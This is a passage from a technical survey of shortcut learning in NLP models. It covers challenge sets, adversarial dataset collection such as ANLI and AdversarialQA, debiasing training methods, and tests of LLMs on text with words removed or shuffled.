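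Calderon and colleagues argue that studies relying on challenge sets and source drops have exaggerated how fragile models are. This is a fair warning about using such scores to predict performance on ordinary text, but a low challenge-set score need not be due to difficulty. Models trained directly on HANS soon reach 100%, so the target drop on HANS would be large, although these models may only be learning its templates.

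### What a drop reveals about shortcuts

A target drop shows that a model does worse on the new data than it could have done with training on that data. Such training might have taught it new vocabulary, new labelling conventions or new shortcuts, so even a target drop does not identify a shortcut. A small drop does not prove that a model avoids shortcuts either, because the same shortcut may work on both datasets.

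Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested how well scores on datasets from other sources reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts. They ranked SQuAD-trained models by their scores on five such datasets, and also by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, and compared each model's accuracy on the two groups.

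They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD validation set (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
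| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.81 means that the rankings agree on about 90% of pairs, while 0.09 means about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two of the five out-of-distribution datasets were therefore much worse guides than an ordinary SQuAD test. Rankings that agree on most pairs can still disagree about which model is best. The model with the best NewsQA score could depend on shortcuts 23% more than the least dependent model.

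Shared shortcuts are part of the explanation. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each of the other datasets, it still relied on SQuAD's shortcuts to some extent. After training on TriviaQA or SearchQA, its relative loss of accuracy on questions where a shortcut failed was about five times as large as after training on SQuAD. TriviaQA, the best dataset for exposing shortcuts, was thus one of the worst for training a model to avoid them. This measure of reliance has the same weakness as SNLI's hard subset, since questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons.

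A natural shift becomes much more informative when researchers combine it with a controlled test of the suspected cue. The reweighting method described above can then estimate how much of the drop the cue explains. Suppose a model scores 85% on the original data and 70% on the new data:

1. The cue points to the right answer in 80% of the original examples but only 50% of the new ones.
2. On the original data, the model is right 90% of the time when the cue is helpful and 65% when it is misleading, which gives the overall 85%.
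3. With the new mix, these two rates would give 77.5%. The weaker cue could therefore explain up to 7.5 of the 15 points lost.
4. The researchers now edit the original examples so that only the cue changes from helpful to misleading. Accuracy falls by 10 points, not 25, so most of the gap in step 2 came from other differences between the examples.
5. The cue's share of the drop is then about 0.3 × 10, or 3 points, if the model relies on it equally in both kinds of text.

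The edited examples show that the model uses the cue, and testing on data from another source gives a rough idea of how much this lowers performance on other text. In this invented case, the model does use the shortcut, but that causes only a fifth of the drop.

### Large language models

All these methods need a known source of training data to compare with, but researchers usually don't know what a prompted LLM was trained on. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, such a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles part of its training data.

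*Contextures* (2025) argues that test examples rarely fall outside a very large training set, so researchers should study changes in how common each kind of text is. This is sensible for differences in genre, but it assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, so it does not cover changes in the task or the labelling convention. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares sets of prompts from actual users, which avoids the question of what the model was trained on.

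Researchers can create a limited shift within a prompt by taking the solved examples from one domain and the test question from another. Calderon and colleagues did this with four examples per prompt and a smaller set of three domains per task. GPT-4 scored 87.0% on NLI when the examples came from the same genre as the test pair and 86.0% when they came from another. The best fine-tuned model dropped slightly more, from 91.0% to 89.0%, but still scored higher than GPT-4. On reading comprehension, the source of the examples made almost no difference to GPT-4's score.

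This experiment measures how much the examples in the prompt matter, not whether GPT-4's training data included similar text. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so even this kind of drop between sources is undefined. The test sets from Miller and colleagues have been public since 2020 and may be in the training data of newer LLMs, so a high score on the Amazon questions would be weak evidence that such a model can handle unfamiliar text.

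## Building datasets and training models to resist shortcuts

Researchers have tried to reduce reliance on shortcuts in three main ways. They ask people to write examples that a model gets wrong, remove or down-weight examples that are too easy, or change training so that a model gains little from using a shortcut. When one of these changes helps, that can also be evidence of why the model failed, but usually more than one explanation fits.

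### Writing examples that fool a model

The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI had no way of knowing whether a model would find their pairs easy. In adversarial data collection, writers try their examples on a model and aim to make it fail. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used this method to build ANLI, an NLI dataset, in three rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. A crowdworker receives a passage of several sentences, which serves as the premise, and a target label. The worker writes a hypothesis to fit that label.
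2. The target model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label. If the model chooses the target label, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in the later ones.
3. If the model chooses another label, two other people check the pair. A third breaks the tie if they disagree, and the team discards pairs on which the writer and the verifiers still disagree.
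4. The team adds the new pairs to the training data and trains a stronger target model for the next round.

In one premise from the third round, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the premise, but the target model answered "neutral".

| Round | Passages | Target model | Its training data | Confirmed errors | Average tries |
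|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | BERT-large | SNLI, MNLI | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Wikipedia | RoBERTa (several copies) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | RoBERTa (several copies) | the same and round 2 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

"Confirmed errors" gives the share of all written pairs that the model got wrong and the verifiers accepted. In rounds 2 and 3, a randomly chosen copy of the model answered each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, while the 162,865 training pairs also include pairs that the model labelled correctly and nobody checked.

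The next table shows accuracy on the test set of each round and on ordinary data.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| BERT | the same and rounds 1–3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
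| RoBERTa | the same and round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa | the same and round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

BERT scored 0% in round 1 because the test set consists of that model's mistakes. The RoBERTa target models scored low on their own rounds for the same reason (19.3% and 20.4%, where guessing would give 33%). BERT was not the target in round 3, so its results there are a fairer test of how much the earlier rounds prepare a model for later ones. Training on rounds 1 and 2 raised its round 3 score from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is still only chance level.

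ANLI removed the old hypothesis cues but seems to have added new ones. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29.4% and 33.1% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI and FEVER to its training data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. On rounds 2 and 3, this is within three points of the RoBERTa that also received the premise. They conclude that these test sets are too hard for the full model to do better than a guess from the hypothesis. That may be true, but the hypotheses must still contain usable cues. These may come from writers' attempts to fool the model. If the model associates negation with contradiction, writers will put negation into entailed hypotheses, and negation then becomes a cue for entailment.

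Models also seem to have learned the habits of individual writers. Some ANLI test pairs came from workers who had written nothing in the training set. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 31.4% on these pairs and 31.1% on the whole test set. After training on all three rounds of ANLI as well, it scored 49.7% on these pairs and 53.7% overall. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but BERT shows the same pattern. It scored 0.1 points higher on these pairs than overall before training on ANLI, and 4.2 points lower afterwards.

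Training on ANLI mainly corrected the weaknesses that the people writing its examples had found. Numbers or quantities featured in 38% of the round 1 examples that the team examined and 32% of those from round 2, and RoBERTa's accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its accuracy barely changed on tests that add a distracting negation (61.9% to 62.2%) or extra overlapping words (67.9% to 67.4%), which suggests that ANLI did not end the model's reliance on these two familiar cues.

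### AdversarialQA and Dynabench

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) collected three sets of 12,000 reading comprehension questions, now known together as AdversarialQA. Workers followed SQuAD's procedure, but the team accepted a question only if a model trained on SQuAD got it wrong. The model was BiDAF for the first set, BERT for the second and RoBERTa for the third. The model's answer counted as wrong if its word-overlap F1 with the worker's answer was at most 40%.

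The questions share fewer words with their passages than SQuAD's do. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the set written against RoBERTa. The instructions told workers to avoid words from the passage, which may explain part of this difference. The questions also became harder for people as the models improved. Human F1 was 78.5% on the BiDAF set, 76.9% on the BERT set and 73.7% on the RoBERTa set.

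Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with different random settings to test how far the questions depended on one particular copy of the model. The original BERT had matched none of the workers' answers exactly, but retrained copies got 18.9% of the test questions exactly right, and retrained copies of RoBERTa got 16.1%. The data and model designs were unchanged, so some of what looks like a model's blind spot is due to chance in a single training run, as with the 100 copies of BERT described earlier.

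The team then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind. The table shows F1 on test questions of each kind and on parts of DROP and Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8% | 53.8% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 39.4% | 62.8% |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0% | 64.3% | 51.5% | 39.9% | 55.4% | 66.9% |
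| Written against BERT | 75.1% | 60.7% | 49.8% | 38.8% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1% | 57.1% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 51.2% | 61.6% |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model, helped it answer questions it had previously got wrong almost as much as training it on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. RoBERTa could therefore learn to answer many of the questions it had failed, and its failures after training on SQuAD came partly from gaps in that dataset. BiDAF scored only 11.6% on questions written to fool it, even after training on such questions, so changing the data was not enough for that model.

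The stronger the model that the writers had to fool, the less useful their questions were as training data for ordinary SQuAD. But when Bartolo and colleagues combined the questions written to fool RoBERTa with all of SQuAD, F1 on SQuAD was 86.5%, compared with 86.3% after training on SQuAD alone, and F1 on those questions rose from 26.7% to 45.9%.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public web platform. It opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Each task continues in rounds, and the paper proposed measuring progress by how often people fool the current model. A fixed test set loses its value once models score close to the maximum, but writers can keep looking for new mistakes.

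However, the error rate depends on the writers and the passages as well as the model. In ANLI, it rose from 8.1% in round 2 to 8.6% in round 3 because the team added new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%. Kiela and colleagues expect linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers do, so error rates from different groups of writers are not comparable.

### Whether the data measure one model's weaknesses

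Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a test set built from a target model's errors rewards other models for being different from the target, whether or not they are better. Suppose the target model gets 10% of all possible examples wrong, and the test set consists of those errors. A second model also gets 10% wrong, but on entirely different examples. A third gets 5% wrong, all of them examples that the target model also misses. The second model would score 100% on the test set and the third only 50%, although the third makes half as many errors overall.

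| Model | Accuracy on all examples | Accuracy on the target model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% | 0% |
| Second | 90% | 100% |
| Third | 95% | 50% |

The third model is the best of the three, but the second scores highest on the adversarial benchmark. A developer could try to produce a model like the second on purpose by avoiding the text used to pre-train the target model.

The ANLI and AdversarialQA results contain milder cases. In ANLI, after training on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa did better than BERT on both datasets but worse on rounds 2 and 3, which were written against RoBERTa. In AdversarialQA, after training on SQuAD and all three new sets, BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on the questions written against RoBERTa (54.2% to 52.7%), and RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on those written against BERT (65.1% to 62.2%).

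Using several target models reduces the problem. For the fourth round of NLI, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different architectures. Using several models does not answer Bowman and Dahl's second objection, that the test set no longer covers skills the target models have already mastered. A new model could lack one of those skills without any effect on its score. Bowman and Dahl would keep a conventional test set for regular use and add occasional competitions that measure how hard each of several systems is to fool.

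### Training on adversarial data

The objection concerns test sets, but adversarial examples might still be good training data. ANLI and AdversarialQA can't settle this, because their examples differ from ordinary ones in several ways besides the presence of a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) therefore ran a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions either with no model present or to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA. All groups received the same passages and base pay, and the adversarial groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

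The researchers made two training sets from the BERT group's questions. One contained only questions that had fooled the model, and the other was a random sample of all the group's questions, whether or not they had fooled it. A third set contained standard questions. All three had 11,330 questions, with the same number for each passage. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 after training on each.

| Test data | Standard questions | All attempts to fool BERT | Successful attempts only |
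|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA (written against RoBERTa) | 23.4% | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| DROP | 38.9% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| SQuAD | 82.2% | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| NewsQA | 61.9% | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| TriviaQA | 58.3% | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| SearchQA | 33.0% | 23.6% | 21.5% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on AdversarialQA and DROP, both collected adversarially, but worsened them on most other datasets. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 datasets from other sources when trained on standard questions. Adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones reduced the differences but did not reverse the general pattern.

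Workers were randomly assigned to write each set of questions, so the differences must come from the presence of the model and the bonus. Workers who tried to fool BERT wrote fewer questions about dates and people, which it probably answered well. As a result, the adversarial data cover some common types of question less thoroughly. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of their attempts, whether or not they fooled BERT, needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the standard questions. This probably explains some of the gain on DROP, which has many arithmetic questions.

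Keeping only the questions that fooled the model made the results worse on most of the test sets. Writers' errors may be one reason, since a model that answers correctly is still counted as fooled if the answer key is wrong. In ANLI, the verifiers confirmed only about half of the pairs on which the model disagreed with the writer. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, so similar errors could have affected the set that fooled the model more than the other sets.

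Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that a few rounds of adversarial data collection are not enough, because each round exposes only some of a model's weaknesses. They collected 20 rounds of NLI data for a small set of passages, both with and without asking annotators to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial pairs made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on the other pairs. The adversarial pairs were also more varied and contained fewer artefacts.

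The two studies differ in task, number of rounds and type of test, so both results can be right. Twenty rounds on a few passages may cover most of what people can ask about those passages, which would be much harder for all of Wikipedia. The experts' test also differs from Kaushik and colleagues' 12 existing datasets, since the shortcuts that work on the standard training questions may also work on some of those datasets.

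### Filtering out easy examples

Adversarial filtering uses a model to select from examples that already exist, so nobody has to write new ones. A well-known version is AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). It works as follows:

1. A language model, fine-tuned on a small part of the dataset, turns every other example into a list of numbers. These lists stay the same from then on.
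2. The program splits the examples at random into two parts, trains a simple linear classifier on one part and tests it on the other. It repeats this many times with new splits.
3. Each example gets a predictability score, the share of its appearances in the test part in which the classifier labelled it correctly.
4. The program removes a fixed number of examples with the highest scores, provided the scores are above a threshold.
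5. It returns to step 2 with the remaining examples, and stops when the dataset reaches a chosen size or when too few examples are above the threshold.

As in SNLI's hard subset, a single round of filtering can reverse a cue. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain "not", and 800 of them are contradictions. A classifier that relies on "not" gets those 800 right. If the program removes 750 of them, only 50 of the remaining 250 hypotheses with "not" are contradictions. That is one in five, below the one in three expected by chance, so "not" now predicts that a pair is not a contradiction. AFLite trains new classifiers after each removal, and these can learn the reversed cue. The program then starts to remove the examples that this cue makes easy. AFLite can't remove cues that a linear classifier can't find in the lists of numbers from step 1.

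A classifier can also find an example easy for legitimate reasons. "A man is sleeping" contradicts "A man is awake" because of what the words mean, and AFLite will tend to remove such pairs if the embeddings it uses capture this. Bowman and Dahl warn that filtering can systematically eliminate language phenomena that the task requires but the filtering model already handles. A drop in accuracy after filtering is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on artefacts, since accuracy would also drop if the filter had removed only legitimately easy examples.

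A researcher can give examples less weight in training instead of deleting them. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) used a hypothesis-only model to estimate *P*(*y* | *h*), the probability of the correct label *y* given only the hypothesis *h*. They weighted each training pair by 1/*P*(*y* | *h*).

Suppose 100 pairs have hypotheses of the same type, of which 90 are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailments. Each pair is weighted by 1/*P*(*y* | *h*), where *P*(*y* | *h*) is the probability of its label given its hypothesis. Each contradiction therefore gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each of the others gets 1/0.05, or 20. The total weight is then 100 for every label, so the hypothesis no longer predicts the label. Because a small error in a low probability changes the weight greatly, Zhang and colleagues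 used 1/[(1 − *ε*)*P*(*y* | *h*) + *ε*] instead. With *ε* = 0.1, the weight of 20 falls to 6.9.

They trained DIIN with *ε* = 0.1 and tested it on its own dataset and on SICK and JOCI, whose hypotheses were not written by crowdworkers.

| Training data and method | Own test data | Hard subset | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, equal weights | 87.0% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| SNLI, new weights | 83.6% | 76.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
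| MNLI, equal weights | 76.2% | 66.2% | 56.7% | 41.2% |
| MNLI, new weights | 71.5% | 66.1% | 58.4% | 48.8% |

The largest gain, 7.6 points, came when the model was trained on MNLI and tested on JOCI. This was also the only case in which a hypothesis-only model trained on one dataset did worse than guessing on the other, so MNLI's cues mislead a model on JOCI. The gain is consistent with the cues having caused some of the errors. In the other three comparisons with SICK and JOCI, the gains were about 1 to 2 points, less than the loss on the model's own test data.

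With stronger weighting (*ε* = 0.02), the gap between easy and hard MNLI pairs shrank from 18.7 to 8.4 points, but accuracy on the hard pairs fell from 66.2% to 62.2%. The gap narrowed because accuracy on the easy pairs fell much further. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a model has improved.

### Training with a biased helper

A helper model can also take part in the training itself. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, both proposed methods of this kind. The researchers first train a helper that can use only the shortcut, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. They then train the main model while combining its probabilities with the helper's. The combination is called a product of experts:

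*q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) *b*(*y* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*y′* | *x*) *b*(*y′* | *x*)

Here *x* is the input, *p* is the main model's probability for a label *y*, *b* is the helper's, and the sum runs over all labels *y′*. Training updates only the main model to lower the usual loss, −log *q*, for the correct label. The researchers discard the helper for testing.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model is undecided, giving each a probability of 0.5. If the helper gives the correct label 0.9, then

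*q* = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The main model computes a score, or logit, for each label, then converts the scores to probabilities. The size of the gradient on the correct label's logit determines how strongly the example changes the model, and it equals 1 − *q*. Without the helper it would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and with the helper it is 0.1. The main model learns little from this example because the helper already predicts the correct label from the shortcut. If the shortcut is misleading and the helper gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, *q* is also 0.1 and the gradient is 0.9, nine times as large as when the shortcut supports the correct label.

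The formula also shows why the method lowers ordinary accuracy. If training succeeds, *q* approaches the true probability of each label, so *p* must approach that probability divided by *b*, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the cue is the only evidence in a pair and makes one label 90% likely. The helper already gives that label 0.9, so the main model learns to give it 0.5. Without the helper, the main model is reduced to chance on such pairs, whereas using the cue would have made it right 90% of the time.

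*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares a later version of the product of experts with several other methods, including the one it proposes, InterpoLL. The table shows the average accuracy of BERT-base over five runs. HANS, the symmetric set and PAWS are the challenge sets described earlier for MNLI, FEVER and QQP, respectively.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric set | QQP | PAWS |
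|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 88.4% | 55.9% | 90.2% | 33.8% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 86.5% | 61.9% | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Weak-learn | 83.8% | 71.8% | 85.6% | 62.1% | 88.3% | 53.2% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 87.8% | 68.7% | 89.8% | 56.9% |

The product of experts gained between 6 and 17.5 points on the challenge sets and lost between 1.1 and 1.9 on ordinary data. The gain on HANS is easier to interpret than the gain on PAWS, because half of the HANS examples are entailments and a model can't raise its score just by rejecting more pairs. Rejecting more pairs could raise the score on PAWS, and none of the methods reached the roughly 69% that a model would score on the Quora part by always answering "no".

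### Methods that need no named shortcut

A hypothesis-only helper is useful only to researchers who already suspect that the hypothesis contains shortcuts. Weak-learn avoids this requirement by using a small or weak model as the helper, on the assumption that such a model learns little besides shortcuts. It did slightly better than the product of experts on all three challenge sets. A gain on HANS is therefore weaker evidence that a particular shortcut was to blame, since giving less weight to easy examples of any kind has a similar effect.

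InterpoLL also starts with a small model. Korakakis and colleagues trained TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT, and called the training examples it got right "majority" examples and those it got wrong "minority" examples. During the training of the main model, they mixed each majority example with a randomly chosen minority example that has the same label:

*z* = (1 − *λ*) *f*(*x*₁) + *λ* *f*(*x*₂)

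Here *f* is the list of numbers the main model uses to represent an input, *x*₁ is the majority example, *x*₂ is the minority example, and *λ* is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The model must then predict the shared label from *z*. In MNLI, for example, an entailed pair with high word overlap might be mixed with an entailed pair with low overlap. Mixing weakens the signal for overlap but keeps anything the two pairs have in common at full strength. Minority examples stay as they are.

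InterpoLL scored highest on the challenge sets in the comparison and lost at most 0.6 points on ordinary data. It also helped larger models. For T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS.

The researchers also tested the methods on GLUE-X, which contains data from other sources for the tasks in GLUE. BERT's average accuracy was 69.3% with ordinary training, 69.5% with Weak-learn and 72.4% with InterpoLL. For models trained on MNLI, Weak-learn gained 9.4 points on HANS but only 0.2 on GLUE-X, while InterpoLL gained 13.2 points on HANS and 2.8 on GLUE-X. Either the overlap shortcut causes few of the errors on ordinary text from other sources, or the methods change how a model handles HANS without changing much else.

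Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could extract the shortcut features from each model's representations. On their scale, where higher means easier, word overlap scored 2.9 after ordinary training and 3.9 after training with a product of experts. The product-of-experts model relied less on overlap for its answers, but overlap was easier to extract from its representations. InterpoLL scored 2.7, with a spread of 0.3, so it avoided this increase but may not have removed any information about overlap.

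The small model only roughly identifies the examples that contradict a shortcut. It placed 95.1% of the known minority examples in MNLI in the minority group, but this figure does not measure how many other examples it put there. A mislabelled pair will usually end up in that group, because a model's correct answer will not match the label.

To test the effect of such errors, the researchers made 5% of the training labels wrong. Accuracy on MNLI fell to 64.8% with InterpoLL, and from 84.9% to 41.8% with ordinary training. The 43-point loss with ordinary training is surprisingly large when 95% of the labels are still correct, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it. All the main tests used English classification tasks, and the largest model was much smaller than current LLMs.

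A recent method for LLMs again requires the shortcut to be named, but needs no training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each test example once for every value of the shortcut, then average the LLM's predictions. If the task is to decide from a biography whether someone is a surgeon, and the shortcut is gender, the LLM is given one version with "he" and one with "she". The average is the same whichever version was the original.

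Averaging the predictions for the "he" and "she" versions of a biography keeps examples in the right order but can distort the probabilities. Suppose "he" appears in 75% of surgeons' biographies in the training data and 25% of the others, and "she" appears in the rest. Under the paper's assumptions, "he" then multiplies the odds of "surgeon" by 3 and "she" divides them by 3. If the rest of a biography makes "surgeon" 80% likely, the odds are 4 to 1. The "he" version then has odds of 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92, and the "she" version has odds of 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57. Their average probability is 0.75 instead of 0.80.

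Matton and colleagues therefore also weight the versions by how probable the LLM finds each text, which gives the exact answer if several further assumptions hold. Their final method uses the plain average instead if it finds signs that these assumptions fail. On two text classification benchmarks and six LLMs, it did better than other methods that need no training, and often came close to models fine-tuned on data without the correlation.

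The approach requires changing the shortcut without changing the evidence for the label, such as by replacing "he" with "she" in a biography. In NLI, removing "not" from a hypothesis changes its meaning and often the correct label, so the approach can't be applied to that cue in the same way.

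## Telling a shortcut from a memorised answer or background knowledge

Suppose a researcher removes the nouns from the premise "The lawyer sent the letter on Friday" and the hypothesis "The lawyer never sent the letter". This leaves "The sent the on" and "The never sent the". An LLM may still give the correct answer, "contradiction", because "never" is a cue for that label. It might also recognise a benchmark item from the remaining words and repeat the label it has memorised. With other items, it might already know that the hypothesis is true or false. The three explanations predict different results:

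| Explanation | Items that should survive the damage | New items written after training |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | those whose cue words remain | survive if they contain the same cues |
| Recalled item | those in the model's training data | do not survive |
| Background knowledge | those whose answer is a known fact | survive if they concern facts the model learned in training |

### Earlier tests on encoders

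Researchers first ran such tests on fine-tuned encoders. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) list the scores from two earlier studies they ran with Marianna Apidianaki and Jörg Tiedemann in 2021 and 2022. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.9% to 72.8% when nouns were removed from the test pairs, although people found many of these pairs hard or impossible to label. When nouns were removed from the training pairs too, it scored 77.5%. Scores fell further on other tasks. On CoLA, where a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, RoBERTa's score fell from 64.0 to 17.8 on a scale where 0 means no relation to the correct answers.

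In two 2021 papers, Koustuv Sinha and colleagues found that NLI models give the same label to many reorderings of a sentence pair, and that encoders pre-trained on shuffled text do only slightly worse on later tasks. All these encoders had trained on the benchmarks' own training sets, so they could have learned the cues there. An LLM's training data may also include the test items.

### Eight LLMs on damaged text

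Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the word-removal and word-order tests on eight LLMs. Four have public weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and OLMo 3 in two sizes), and four run on a provider's servers (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). Only Grok reasoned before answering. The tests damaged the input in 19 ways, including removing one class of words, keeping only certain classes, shuffling single words or short groups, and removing the premise. The hosted models were tested on ten or fewer of these.

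Damaged text can bias a model towards one label. When nouns were removed from MNLI pairs, Muse Glimmer gave 96% of the pairs the same label. To correct for this bias, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used centred accuracy. They took the model's score for each label (the logarithm of its probability), subtracted that label's average score over all items with the same kind of damage, and chose the label with the highest result.

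| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for one pair | −1.2 | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| Average over all pairs | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| Difference | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

In this invented case, the raw answer is "neutral" and the centred answer is "entailment". The model still gives "neutral" the highest probability, but that probability is lower than usual for such text, while the probability of "entailment" is much higher than usual. On MNLI without nouns, this correction raised the share of above-chance performance that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept from 22% (raw accuracy) to 49% (centred accuracy).

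This share of above-chance performance is the study's main measure, the retention score:

*R* = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

An *R* of 100 means accuracy did not fall, and an *R* of 0 means it fell to chance, which is 33.3% with three labels. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on clean MNLI. Without nouns, its *R* was 63, which corresponds to an accuracy of 33.3 + 0.63 × (88.9 − 33.3), or about 68%. On ANLI, which people wrote to fool models, it scored 75.2% on clean text and had an *R* of 29 without nouns, or about 45% accuracy.

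| Model | Clean MNLI | Clean ANLI | *R* without nouns: MNLI | *R* without nouns: ANLI | *R* with words shuffled: MNLI | *R* with words shuffled: ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 |
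| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36 | 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43 | 38 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, every model that answered directly kept more of its above-chance performance on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%), and the two OLMo models differed little despite their different sizes. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the contrast between the datasets to the cues in MNLI. ANLI may also depend more on details, since its premises are longer. For example, when numbers were removed, the four open models kept 96% to 98% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but 65% to 71% on ANLI.

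Cues in the hypothesis can't be the only reason why damaged MNLI pairs are easier. When the premise was missing altogether, GPT-4o retained 37% on ANLI and only 26% on MNLI. Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek also retained more on ANLI, while Qwen and both OLMo models retained more on MNLI.

Grok seems to be an exception because it retained almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Its smaller gap may come partly from the scoring, since Grok and Mistral Large 3, which has the next smallest gap, return no label scores and their figures are raw accuracies. Grok's 38% on ANLI is harder to explain that way, because raw scoring usually lowers retention. One model tested on 400 items per task is too little evidence to establish that reasoning reduces reliance on shortcuts.

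### Looking for memorised items

If LLMs survive the damage because they remember MNLI, they should show signs of having read it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for such signs in three ways:

1. They hid a word and asked Qwen to restore it. At first it succeeded in up to 70% of sentence-pair items, but it was mostly copying the word from the other sentence. With words that occurred nowhere else in the item, it succeeded in 29% of MNLI items and between 27% and 34% of ANLI items.
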